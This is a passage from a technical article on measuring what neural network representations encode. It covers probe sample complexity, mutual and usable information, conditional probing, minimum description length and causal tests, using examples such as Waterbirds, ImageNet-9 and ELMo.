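Every activation has noise of variance 1, and $\mu$ is the strength of the signal. The best classifier uses the sign of the first activation and is right with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $\mu=2$, that is 97.7%.

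Now fit a nearest-mean probe, which averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closer average. If the two classes are balanced, the boundary passes near zero and the probe's weights are, up to scale,

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ih_i=(\mu,0,\dots,0)+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d/n).$$

Each weight has an error with variance $1/n$, and there are $d$ of them, so the squared length of $w$ is about $\mu^2+d/n$. For a new example, $y\,w^\top h$ has a mean of about $\mu^2$ and a variance equal to that squared length. The probe is right when this quantity is positive, which gives

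$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2+d/n}}\right).$$

With $\mu=2$ and the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50, the probe's accuracy on the same representation is about 72% with 50 examples, 92% with 500 and 97% with 5,000.

Solving for $n$ gives the sample complexity for a target accuracy $a$. With $q=\Phi^{-1}(a)$,

$$n\approx\frac{d}{\mu^4/q^2-\mu^2},$$

provided that $\mu$ is greater than $q$. If it isn't, the target is out of reach. For 95%, $q$ is 1.645.

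| Signal $\mu$ | Activations $d$ | Best possible accuracy | Examples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 97.7% | 1,070 |
| 2 | 512 | 97.7% | 270 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1.7 | 2,048 | 95.5% | 10,400 |

The number of balanced examples a probe needs is proportional to the number of activations, although all but one of them are irrelevant to the label. It depends even more on the signal, especially when the best possible accuracy is close to the target. These two effects can't be separated from a single count, because a representation with 512 activations and a signal of 2 needs about 270 examples, and so does one with 2,048 activations and a signal of 2.47.

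The probe's assumptions matter at least as much. Suppose we assume that only one activation matters and have the probe pick the one whose average differs most between the classes. With 20 examples, the largest spurious average among the 2,047 irrelevant activations is about 0.8, well below the signal of 2, so the probe almost always picks the right activation and reaches about 97.7% accuracy. The nearest-mean probe needs more than 50 times as many examples to reach 95%.

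That advantage disappears if the network spreads the same signal evenly over all 2,048 activations. Each activation carries a signal of only $2/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.044, and a probe that picks one of them is right about 52% of the time. The nearest-mean probe performs exactly as before, because rotating the representation doesn't affect it. The number of examples a sparse probe needs therefore depends on how the network arranges a feature among its activations, as well as on how strongly it represents the feature.

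A count, like a probe's accuracy, means something only with the probing procedure attached.

### Five hundred birds and 2,048 activations

Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds uses about 500 balanced images for 2,048 activations, which is in the range where these effects are large. A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of so few points, so the result depends on which of the many perfect fits the procedure selects.

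The $\ell_1$ penalty favours fits that use few activations, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues. The nearest-mean probe in the Gaussian example would need about 2.3 times as many examples for the same improvement. Waterbirds representations are not Gaussian, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much data a better-suited penalty can replace.

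The gain may not come from sparsity. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retrained last layers by gradient descent and found that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties performed similarly. They believe this is because gradient training with an $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't produce sparse weights. With a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty, their version reached 92.4% on Waterbirds, so keeping the weights small may be enough. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports that linear probes can overfit on some tasks, and suggests this may be because the best probes for those tasks ignore parts of the representation.

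Probing the network at an earlier point can require many more examples. Before global average pooling, a ResNet-50's last grid has 100,352 values, the dimension that Hill and colleagues list for their image networks. If the signal stayed at 2, the nearest-mean probe would need about 52,000 examples for 95% accuracy, compared with 1,070 after pooling. Pooling may weaken the signal, in which case the grid contains more information about the feature, but a probe needs either a lot of data or strong assumptions to use it. The attention module described earlier makes such an assumption by applying one set of weights to whole positions.

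### Curves for ImageNet-9

Kirichenko and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for ImageNet-9, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for the nine classes. Their baseline, fitted on all 45,000 original training images, correctly classified 92% of test images that showed only the object on black, but only 86% of those where the object had a random background from another picture. The network could evidently recognise many objects that the baseline got wrong because of the background.

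They then refitted the last layer on images with random backgrounds, alone or with an equal number of original images, and plotted accuracy against the number of random-background images. Refitting significantly improved accuracy on random backgrounds, objects alone and objects pasted onto paintings. The refit that included original images lost little accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some loss is understandable, because the background helps to predict the class in those pictures.

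The curves depend on the kind of test image as well as on the network. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, refitting needed all 45,000 images to give even a small improvement. The researchers attribute this to the images differing from photographs mostly in ways other than the background. Adding balanced examples can't help much when the balanced feature isn't what causes the errors.

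With 45,000 images, there are about 22 examples for every activation. Kirichenko and colleagues considered the $\ell_1$ penalty unnecessary here and used an untuned $\ell_2$ penalty. The refit reduced the influence of the background but did not remove it. The baseline chose the background's class over the object's in 14.8% of the random-background test images, and the refitted classifier did so in 11.2%. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. The frozen layers may mix objects with backgrounds, or the objects in those images may be hard to recognise.

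### Three ways the count misleads

Nobody has agreed on a tolerance for core features, and changing it can reverse a ranking. For the MNIST digits, the eight-number code needs more examples than either alternative if the tolerance is a loss of 0.1, but fewer if it is 0.75, since it alone had got below 0.75 at 60 examples. The two Gaussian representations that need equally many examples for 95% accuracy also change places:

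| Target accuracy | $\mu=2$, $d=512$ | $\mu=2.47$, $d=2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | 124 |
| 95% | 270 | 270 |
| 97% | 980 | 460 |

Whitney and colleagues recommend publishing the tolerance and the probing procedure as part of a benchmark. They suggest setting the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs of the full evaluation set, which guarantees that the target is achievable. This doesn't work for a small balanced set. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images scored 35.6% on its worst group, so almost any representation would meet a tolerance based on that score. A target slightly below the architecture's ceiling, such as 90% for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, is better because it is demanding but achievable. Using several tolerances is better still, because it shows whether the ranking of representations depends on the tolerance.

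Minority examples are scarce, so the curve often ends before it reaches the tolerance. The 1,070 balanced examples in the Gaussian model would require about 268 from each of four groups. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. They make up 0.85% of the training portraits, so finding 268 would take about 31,000 portraits collected at random.

The point where the curve crosses the tolerance is also uncertain because the test set has few minority examples. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 95% on that group has a standard error of about 1.6 points. In the Gaussian model, lowering the target by that amount reduces the required count from 1,070 to about 670, and raising it by the same amount increases the count to about 2,550.

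A probe's score can still improve when its retraining data is not perfectly balanced. LaBonte and colleagues replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total number of retraining examples constant. On CelebA, cutting the worst group to a quarter left 23 blond men, 161 blond women, 92 non-blond men and 92 non-blond women. Averaged over the four standard benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the total gain over the original network. Some of that gain came from balancing the classes (the two hair colours on CelebA), which the researchers call a major factor on CelebA and CivilComments, so the 67% overstates what a few worst-group examples, such as the 23 blond men, contribute. On Waterbirds, results became inconsistent when fewer than ten worst-group examples remained.

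LaBonte and colleagues also selected their examples, labelling only the pictures on which the finished network and an earlier version of it disagreed most. This method needed as few as 20 labels and reached 93.0% on Waterbirds. But such a count isn't comparable with the sample complexity of a representation, because the method starts from the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, and it uses a separate set of group-labelled images to choose its settings.

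A strong pretrained model can learn a new concept from a few examples, even if nothing in its training required that concept. For example, if a network represents beaks, feet and plumage in detail, a probe may learn an arbitrary category of birds from a few dozen pictures. The low count then reflects the richness of the representation and doesn't show that the network had already formed the category. Theory also predicts that general pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) bounds the number of labelled examples that a linear probe needs on a network pretrained without labels. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the network class, whereas training such a network directly on labels would normally need more data for a more complex class.

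### Counting against a baseline

The remedy for the pretraining problem is to measure the count twice, with the same probing procedure, tolerance and balanced examples, and to report the ratio

$$\frac{n_\varepsilon(\phi_{\text{baseline}})}{n_\varepsilon(\phi_{\text{trained}})}.$$

A ratio of 4 means that a probe needs a quarter as many labels after training as before. Comparing with the starting weights again measures what this training run added, while comparing with the raw input measures what the whole network contributes.

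The ratio of the example counts two representations need can show a difference that is barely visible in their accuracy on large samples. Suppose training leaves the signal at 2 but reduces the number of noisy activations from 2,048 to 512. With 50 examples, the nearest-mean probe's accuracy rises from 72% to 86%. With 5,000 examples, it rises by less than half a point, because both representations are near their common limit of 97.7%. The ratio of the counts is 4 at every target accuracy below that limit. This agrees with findings from language models, cited by Whitney and colleagues, in which trained networks clearly outperformed random ones only after researchers restricted the probe's capacity or its data.

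The ratio is constant in this example only because the signal did not change. When training also strengthens the signal, the ratio varies with the tolerance, so reporting it for more than one target is useful.

The data often give only a bound on the ratio. On Waterbirds with a target of 90%, the ImageNet weights that training started from reach only 88.7% with all of the roughly 500 balanced images, while the network trained on Waterbirds exceeds the target with the same number. The ImageNet weights thus need more than 500 images, if they can reach 90% at all, and the trained network needs 500 or fewer. Training evidently lowered the count, but measuring by how much would require fitting probes with fewer balanced images on the trained network and with more on the ImageNet weights.

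## Measures from information theory

Mutual information is the number of bits that a representation provides about a label to an ideal predictor with unlimited data and computing power. Unlike a sample count, it doesn't depend on the choice of probe or tolerance. No real probe or last layer has these unlimited resources, so researchers have since developed measures that do depend on the probe.

### Mutual information

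Let $Y$ be the label and $R$ the representation, so that $H$ can stand for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),\qquad I(Y;R)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R).$$

Here $H(Y\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation. In balanced Waterbirds data, the two kinds of bird are equally common, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The mutual information $I(Y;R)$ then ranges from 0 bits, when the representation carries no information about the label, to 1 bit, when it determines the label.

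Nobody can compute $H(Y\mid R)$ exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given the representation. A probe supplies a bound. If the probe assigns the probability $q(y\mid r)$ to label $y$, its average loss in bits is

$$\mathbb E[-\log_2 q(Y\mid R)]=H(Y\mid R)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(Y)$ minus the probe's loss is at most $I(Y;R)$. Suppose a probe on balanced Waterbirds data gives its predicted class a probability of 93% on every image and is right 93% of the time. Its loss is 0.37 bits and $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, so the representation holds at least 0.63 bits about the bird's class.

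In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded from this bound that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. On the information-theoretic view this is a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

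But the input contains that information too. Because processing can't increase mutual information, BERT's vectors hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, as Pimentel and colleagues proved. If BERT gives every word in every sentence a distinct vector, the vectors hold exactly as much.

Mutual information ignores the computation needed to use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that an enemy has encrypted. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without the key. Whitney and colleagues add that mutual information also ignores the amount of data needed. Two variables can determine each other completely through a relationship so complicated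 that confirming it takes exponentially many examples.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed to measure a gain over a control instead. Their control function $c$ replaces each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the rest of the sentence. The gain is

$$G=I(Y;R)-I(Y;c(R)).$$

They estimated the gain in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information than the control in only five of them. For grammatical relations between words, it yielded more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They acknowledge, however, that the gain reflects language more than BERT, because it measures how much the surrounding sentence helps to determine a word's grammar. That amount would be the same for any network that gives every word in context a distinct vector.

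In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the mathematics but concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. If a function assigns a different whole number to every possible sentence, its output has as much mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's representation does, but only BERT's representation is useful.

### Usable information

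Xu and colleagues kept the form of mutual information but limited the reader. Their measure, usable information or $\mathcal V$-information, starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed probes, such as all linear probes. Each probe $f$ takes a representation, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

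$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

Usable information is the difference between the uncertainty without the representation and the uncertainty with it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

The family $\mathcal V$ must include probes that ignore their input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a numerical label and a suitable family of linear predictors, it equals the amount of the label's variance that linear regression explains.

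The product example shows how much the two measures can differ. The activations $a$ and $b$ together determine $c=ab$, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But the best linear probe gives every example a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit per label, so the usable information for linear probes is $1-1=0$ bits. A probe with two hidden units can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes the same contrast for highly nonlinear encodings in general.

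Suppose the network's next layer computes $ab$. The information usable by a linear probe then rises from 0 bits in the lower layer to 1 bit in the upper one. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is about wording, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which is 1 bit in both layers.

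Usable information thus reflects the work a network does to make a property easier to extract, but the amount measured depends on the family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes a property, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory. For a core feature in the layer before the classifier, linear probes are a natural choice because the last layer is also linear, so they measure the information that some last layer could use.

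Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested whether probes can tell from BERT's vectors if a noun or verb is singular or plural. With linear probes, the usable information was near its maximum in every layer. They argue from the data processing inequality that a model can use a property only if it is extractable, but they note that an extractable property may go unused. The argument from the inequality is valid for mutual information but not for linear probes at an early layer, because a network can use $ab$ even when a linear probe extracts 0 bits about it from the layer where $a$ and $b$ first appear.

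Limiting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that with $n$ examples, the error of the estimate is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak R_n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how easily the family fits random noise, and $B$ is the largest absolute log-probability that a probe may assign. The guarantee says little about the roughly 500 balanced images of Waterbirds. Even if a probe's probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, the second term alone comes to about 0.95 bits at 90% confidence, and the whole scale is only 1 bit long. Getting that term down to 0.1 bits would take about 45,000 images.

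The theorem also concerns an estimate that fits and scores the probe on the same examples. With 500 images and 2,048 activations, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so this estimate would be close to 1 bit whatever the network had learned. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out examples. The held-out estimate tends to be too low, because a probe fitted on 500 images is rarely the best in its family.

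### Conditional probing

Researchers usually test whether a representation adds anything to a baseline by scoring a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference can be negative even when the representation holds something that the baseline lacks. Suppose the baseline $B$ is a bird's size, which indicates the right class for 85% of waterbirds and 85% of landbirds, and the representation is a single activation. The activation is zero for those birds, and for the other 15% it is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird.

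| Input to a linear probe | Lowest loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.61 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Representation | 0.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |

Subtraction gives $0.15-0.39=-0.24$ bits, as if the network knew less than a ruler. But the representation supplies exactly what size leaves out.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The first probe receives the baseline joined to the representation, and the second receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

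$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R),$$

which is $0.61-0=0.61$ bits in the example.

Hewitt and colleagues used this method to compare the layers of two language models, with linear probes and each model's input layer as the baseline. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech for the middle layer and 0.16 for the top layer. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input layer fades, while the information derived from context persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for names of people and places or for sentence sentiment.

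A researcher studying a shortcut can use the spurious feature as the baseline. In the Waterbirds training set, the kind of bird has an entropy of 0.78 bits, because landbirds are more common, and the background alone provides 0.54 of them. Conditional probing would therefore attribute at most the remaining 0.24 bits to the representation. Using this baseline is an alternative to balancing the data, but it is still limited by the shortage of minority images, since the probe has to learn the difference between the two features from the 240 images in which bird and background don't match.

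Using the starting weights as the baseline would show what training added to a network. For a ResNet-50, the first probe then has 4,096 informative inputs, twice as many as the second, whose extra inputs are all zeros. With 500 balanced images, the first probe may overfit so much more than the second that the estimate comes out negative, although the true value can't be negative.

### Description length

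Usable information measures how well the best probe in a family performs, without accounting for how hard that probe is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this difficulty too. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of $n$ examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

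If Alice and Bob already shared a probe, the cost would be its total loss. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. But they don't share a trained probe, and the message has to convey one somehow. The online code does this without ever sending a weight:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its training procedure and its random seed, and divide the examples into blocks.
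2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
3. Both train the agreed probe on the first block. They get identical probes, because they have the same data and seed.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. Both then train a new probe on the first two blocks, and Alice uses it for the third.
5. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

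If the blocks end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total cost is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights that the probe learns from the first $t_i$ examples. A representation that lets the probe learn from few examples therefore gets a shorter code.

Probes trained on two representations of the same 1,000 examples, split evenly between two labels, might both reach a loss of 0.1 bits per label on new data.

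| Labels sent | Loss per label, first representation | Cost in bits | Loss per label, second representation | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 1.00 | 125 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.96 | 120 |
| 251–500 | 0.12 | 30 | 0.50 | 125 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Total | | 230 | | 470 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits. At the final loss of 0.1, someone who already had the trained probe could send them in 100 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the bits beyond those 100 as the description length of the probe, which is 130 bits for the first representation and 370 for the second. Final accuracy would probably not distinguish the two representations.

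The first block makes up more than half of the shorter code, so the choice of blocks matters for small datasets. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of nearly a million words. These fractions don't suit a set of 500 balanced bird pictures, where 0.1% is half a picture. Whitney and colleagues also warn that on small datasets the code length varies a lot with the order of the examples, and they average over several random samples.

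A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe openly. Each weight becomes a probability distribution instead of a number, and the code length is

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb E_{\beta}\big[\ell(\theta)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights on which Alice and Bob agree beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $\ell(\theta)$ is the number of bits that a probe with weights $\theta$ needs for all the labels. The first term is the cost of the probe. It is small when the labels leave most weights uncertain, because an uncertain weight needs little precision. The second term is the cost of the labels. Training minimises the sum, and the method that Voita and Titov used also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

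They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task, in which a probe uses ELMo representations to predict either real part-of-speech tags or random tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting that Hewitt and Liang had found poor at distinguishing the real tags from the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Variational code, real and random | Online code, real and random |
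|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 and 267 kbits | 173 and 302 kbits |
| Middle | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 and 470 kbits | 96 and 515 kbits |
| Top | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 and 612 kbits | 115 and 717 kbits |

In the middle layer the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. The lowest layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. There the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, so by selectivity the layer would appear to contain nothing about grammar. The code for the real tags was still shorter, because a probe can generalise from features that words of the same type share but has to learn random tags word by word.

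Voita and Titov report that code lengths stayed stable across ten sizes and types of probe, whereas accuracy did not. This weakens the objection that the experimenter's choice of probe decides the result, but doesn't remove it. Hewitt and colleagues observe that description length also requires a family of probes to optimise over, and the ten probes were all versions of a small neural network, which is a narrow range of families.

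### Surplus description length

A code length describes a particular number of labels, which is a problem when the probe's loss never reaches zero, because every further label adds bits and the total grows without limit. If Alice sends another 9,000 labels in the example above, at 0.1 bits each, the totals become 1,130 and 1,370 bits. The second total is now only 21% larger than the first, although the representations have not changed.

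Whitney and colleagues found that dataset size can reverse the ranking. They computed code lengths for the three layers of ELMo, given here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Lowest layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length, tolerance 0.1 | more than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

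The lowest layer has the shortest description length with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838. On the MNIST digits, the eight-number code also had a shorter description length than the raw pixels at the larger sample size (4,898 against 5,002 nats), although the probe on the code ended with a higher loss.

Their repair, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

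$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. On the loss-data curve this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$. Once the probe reaches the tolerance, further examples add nothing. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the two representations in the example have a surplus of 130 and 370 bits, whether Alice sends 1,000 labels or 10,000.

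The last row of the table also shows a larger difference between ELMo's upper two layers. The top layer's full code is only 24% longer than the middle layer's, but its surplus is more than two and a half times as large, because most of the full code's length comes from errors that remain with both layers.

When the data run out before the probe reaches the tolerance, the measure gives a lower bound, as it does for the lowest layer. This bound can't always show which of two surpluses is larger. For the digits, the surplus was 1,837 nats for the raw pixels and more than 1,705 for the eight-number code. But the probe on the code had a loss of 0.13, and if the loss stayed there, the code's surplus would pass that of the pixels after about 4,400 more examples and keep growing.

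Surplus description length requires as much care in choosing the tolerance as sample complexity does, but it uses more of the curve. If two representations need the same number of examples to reach the tolerance, the one that improves earlier will have the smaller surplus.

### Predicting what a fine-tuned model relies on

Description length measures how easily a probe learns a feature. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) investigated whether pretrained language models tend to rely on features that are easy to learn. They used description length to measure how extractable a core feature and a spurious feature were before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. They then fine-tuned the models on data in which the spurious feature was correlated with the label to varying degrees, and tested which feature the models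 relied on.

Extractability and the evidence in the fine-tuning data together predicted how much the models relied on each feature, in both artificial sequences and more natural English. A model can rely on a spurious feature that is easy to extract even when the training data contain some counterexamples, but it needs fewer counterexamples to rely on the core feature instead if that feature is easy to extract.

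This explains why a network might detect birds adequately and still rely on the background. The background may be easier to extract from a pretrained network, in which case a developer could spot the risk of a shortcut by comparing the two features' code lengths before training the network further. But the finding is a correlation across many models and features, so it indicates only what a new model is likely to do. A short code for the core feature doesn't show that a particular model uses it.

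### Gains without new information

Conditional probing and the gain over a control both subtract the loss of one fitted probe from that of another, and each probe has its own error. If $E_B$ is the error of the probe on the baseline and $E_R$ that of the probe on the representation, the decomposition of the loss given earlier implies

$$\text{estimated gain}=\text{true gain}+E_B-E_R.$$

Pimentel and colleagues noted that the estimated gain can be negative although the true gain never is. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends choosing between probes by comparison with a randomised control rather than by raw loss. The comparison helps only if the real and control probes are fitted about equally well.

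The opposite mistake, a positive estimate when the true gain is zero, may be more dangerous because it looks like a discovery. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in image networks with internal routing signals, such as the weights that decide which part of the network handles an image. Researchers use these signals, together with the network's confidence, to predict whether its answer is correct. When adding the signals improves a probe, they often infer that the signals carry information about errors that the output doesn't.

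Liang and colleagues built a test in which this inference is always wrong. For six trained networks, they kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the record of which answers were correct with random labels whose probabilities depended only on the network's confidence, so routing could not add any information about them. As in conditional probing, they compared a probe given confidence and routing signals with one given confidence and zeros in place of the routing signals. A small neural network probe showed a gain in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a linear probe showed none.

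The cause was a common software default, which kept the version of the small network with the best validation accuracy during training, although the researchers scored the probes by their loss. Accuracy is the same whether a network gives the correct label a probability of 51% or 99%, so the software could keep a version with poor probabilities. On average it kept the baseline probe from epoch 18, although validation loss was lowest at epoch 56. As a result, the baseline's loss was 0.0264 nats above that of the formula that generated the labels, compared with 0.0007 when the researchers selected by loss.

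On the same training runs, selecting by loss instead of accuracy cut the false gains from 50 out of 120 to none. With a separately written probe, the count fell from 83 to none. Selecting by accuracy still produced 80 false gains out of 120 when random noise replaced the routing signals, so the extra inputs didn't have to be meaningful to produce false gains.

After the correction, the comparison had little power to detect real effects. Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal worth about 0.005 nats in two settings, and the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials of each. They also used a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigned the routing signals among images, in proportion to how well each signal fitted the image's output, and checked whether the real assignment gave an unusually large gain. This test detected the planted signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of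 20 in the other, and gave a false alarm in 59 of 3,840 evaluations on the labels without a signal.

Better fitting doesn't remove every gain of this kind, because usable information can increase when mutual information doesn't. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a baseline $O$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 with a probability of 50% when $O$ is 0 and 73% otherwise. The best logistic regression on $O$ predicts the same probability for every value of $O$, because the label is equally likely to be 1 when $O$ is $-1$ as when it is 1. Since $R=O^2$ is a function of $O$, it adds no information about the label. But including it lets the regression fit the probabilities exactly and lowers the loss by 0.026 nats, even with unlimited data.

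A probe for a core feature can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher uses a bird's size as the baseline and finds that the representation adds usable information. The representation may encode something about birds besides their size, or it may encode a nonlinear function of size that a linear probe can't compute from size alone. A more flexible probe on the baseline helps distinguish these cases, if it is fitted properly.

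### Information about the label and relevance to it

The number of bits doesn't show whether a feature is core or spurious under any of these measures. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the mutual information between labels and groups of annotated features in three datasets, one of movie posters and plots labeled by genre and two of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Several of the 20 feature groups with the highest mutual information consisted mainly of spurious features. In one of the emotion datasets, visual effects and the look of surfaces had higher mutual information with the emotion than small facial movements did.

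These values describe the annotations, not the representation of any network. A core feature that fully determines the label always has the highest possible score, $H(Y)$, so no spurious feature can score higher. But the core features in these datasets are fragments, and a fragment such as a twitch of the mouth may well be less informative about the label than a strong shortcut.

The ranking depends on the data. In Waterbirds, the background gives 0.54 bits of information about the type of bird in the training set and 0 bits in balanced data. Film posters and emotional recordings have dozens of cues that would need balancing, and a designer can't put a comedy's plot on a horror film's poster without changing the film itself.

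## Testing whether a represented feature is used

Accuracy, example counts and code lengths measure how well a separate classifier can read a feature, so they don't show whether the network's later layers use it. To test that, researchers change the feature in the input or the activations and record the effect on the output.

### Features that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a feature was useless for the task, then probed for that feature. The task was MultiNLI, which has three possible answers for each pair of sentences. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to choose between the answers. They built similar training sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained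 networks on the same number of pairs from the unrestricted data.

A probe with one hidden layer then predicted the feature for new sentences. The table shows its accuracy for one of the four kinds of network, where guessing would give 50%.

| Probed feature | Unrestricted training data | Feature held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
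| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In the other three kinds of network, the two scores differed by at most three points. Much of the information the probe detected came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. In artificial tasks, they found that probes could detect a feature with accuracy well above chance even when the feature was random noise with respect to the label.

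The past-tense set probably included some sentences in other tenses, because the rules that selected it agreed with the probing benchmark's tense labels on only 89% of sentences. The experiment shows that the probe's score is the same whether or not tense is useful for the network's task, but it doesn't show that an ordinary MultiNLI network ignores tense.

### Outweighed or unused

If a network misclassifies every waterbird on land, the bird may have no influence on its output, or too little to change the classification. In the earlier simple model of the last layer, with $c=+1$ for a waterbird and $s=+1$ for water, suppose the logit for "waterbird" is $3s+c$.

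| Picture | Logit, $3s+c$ | Logit without the background, $s=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 2 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −4 | −1 |

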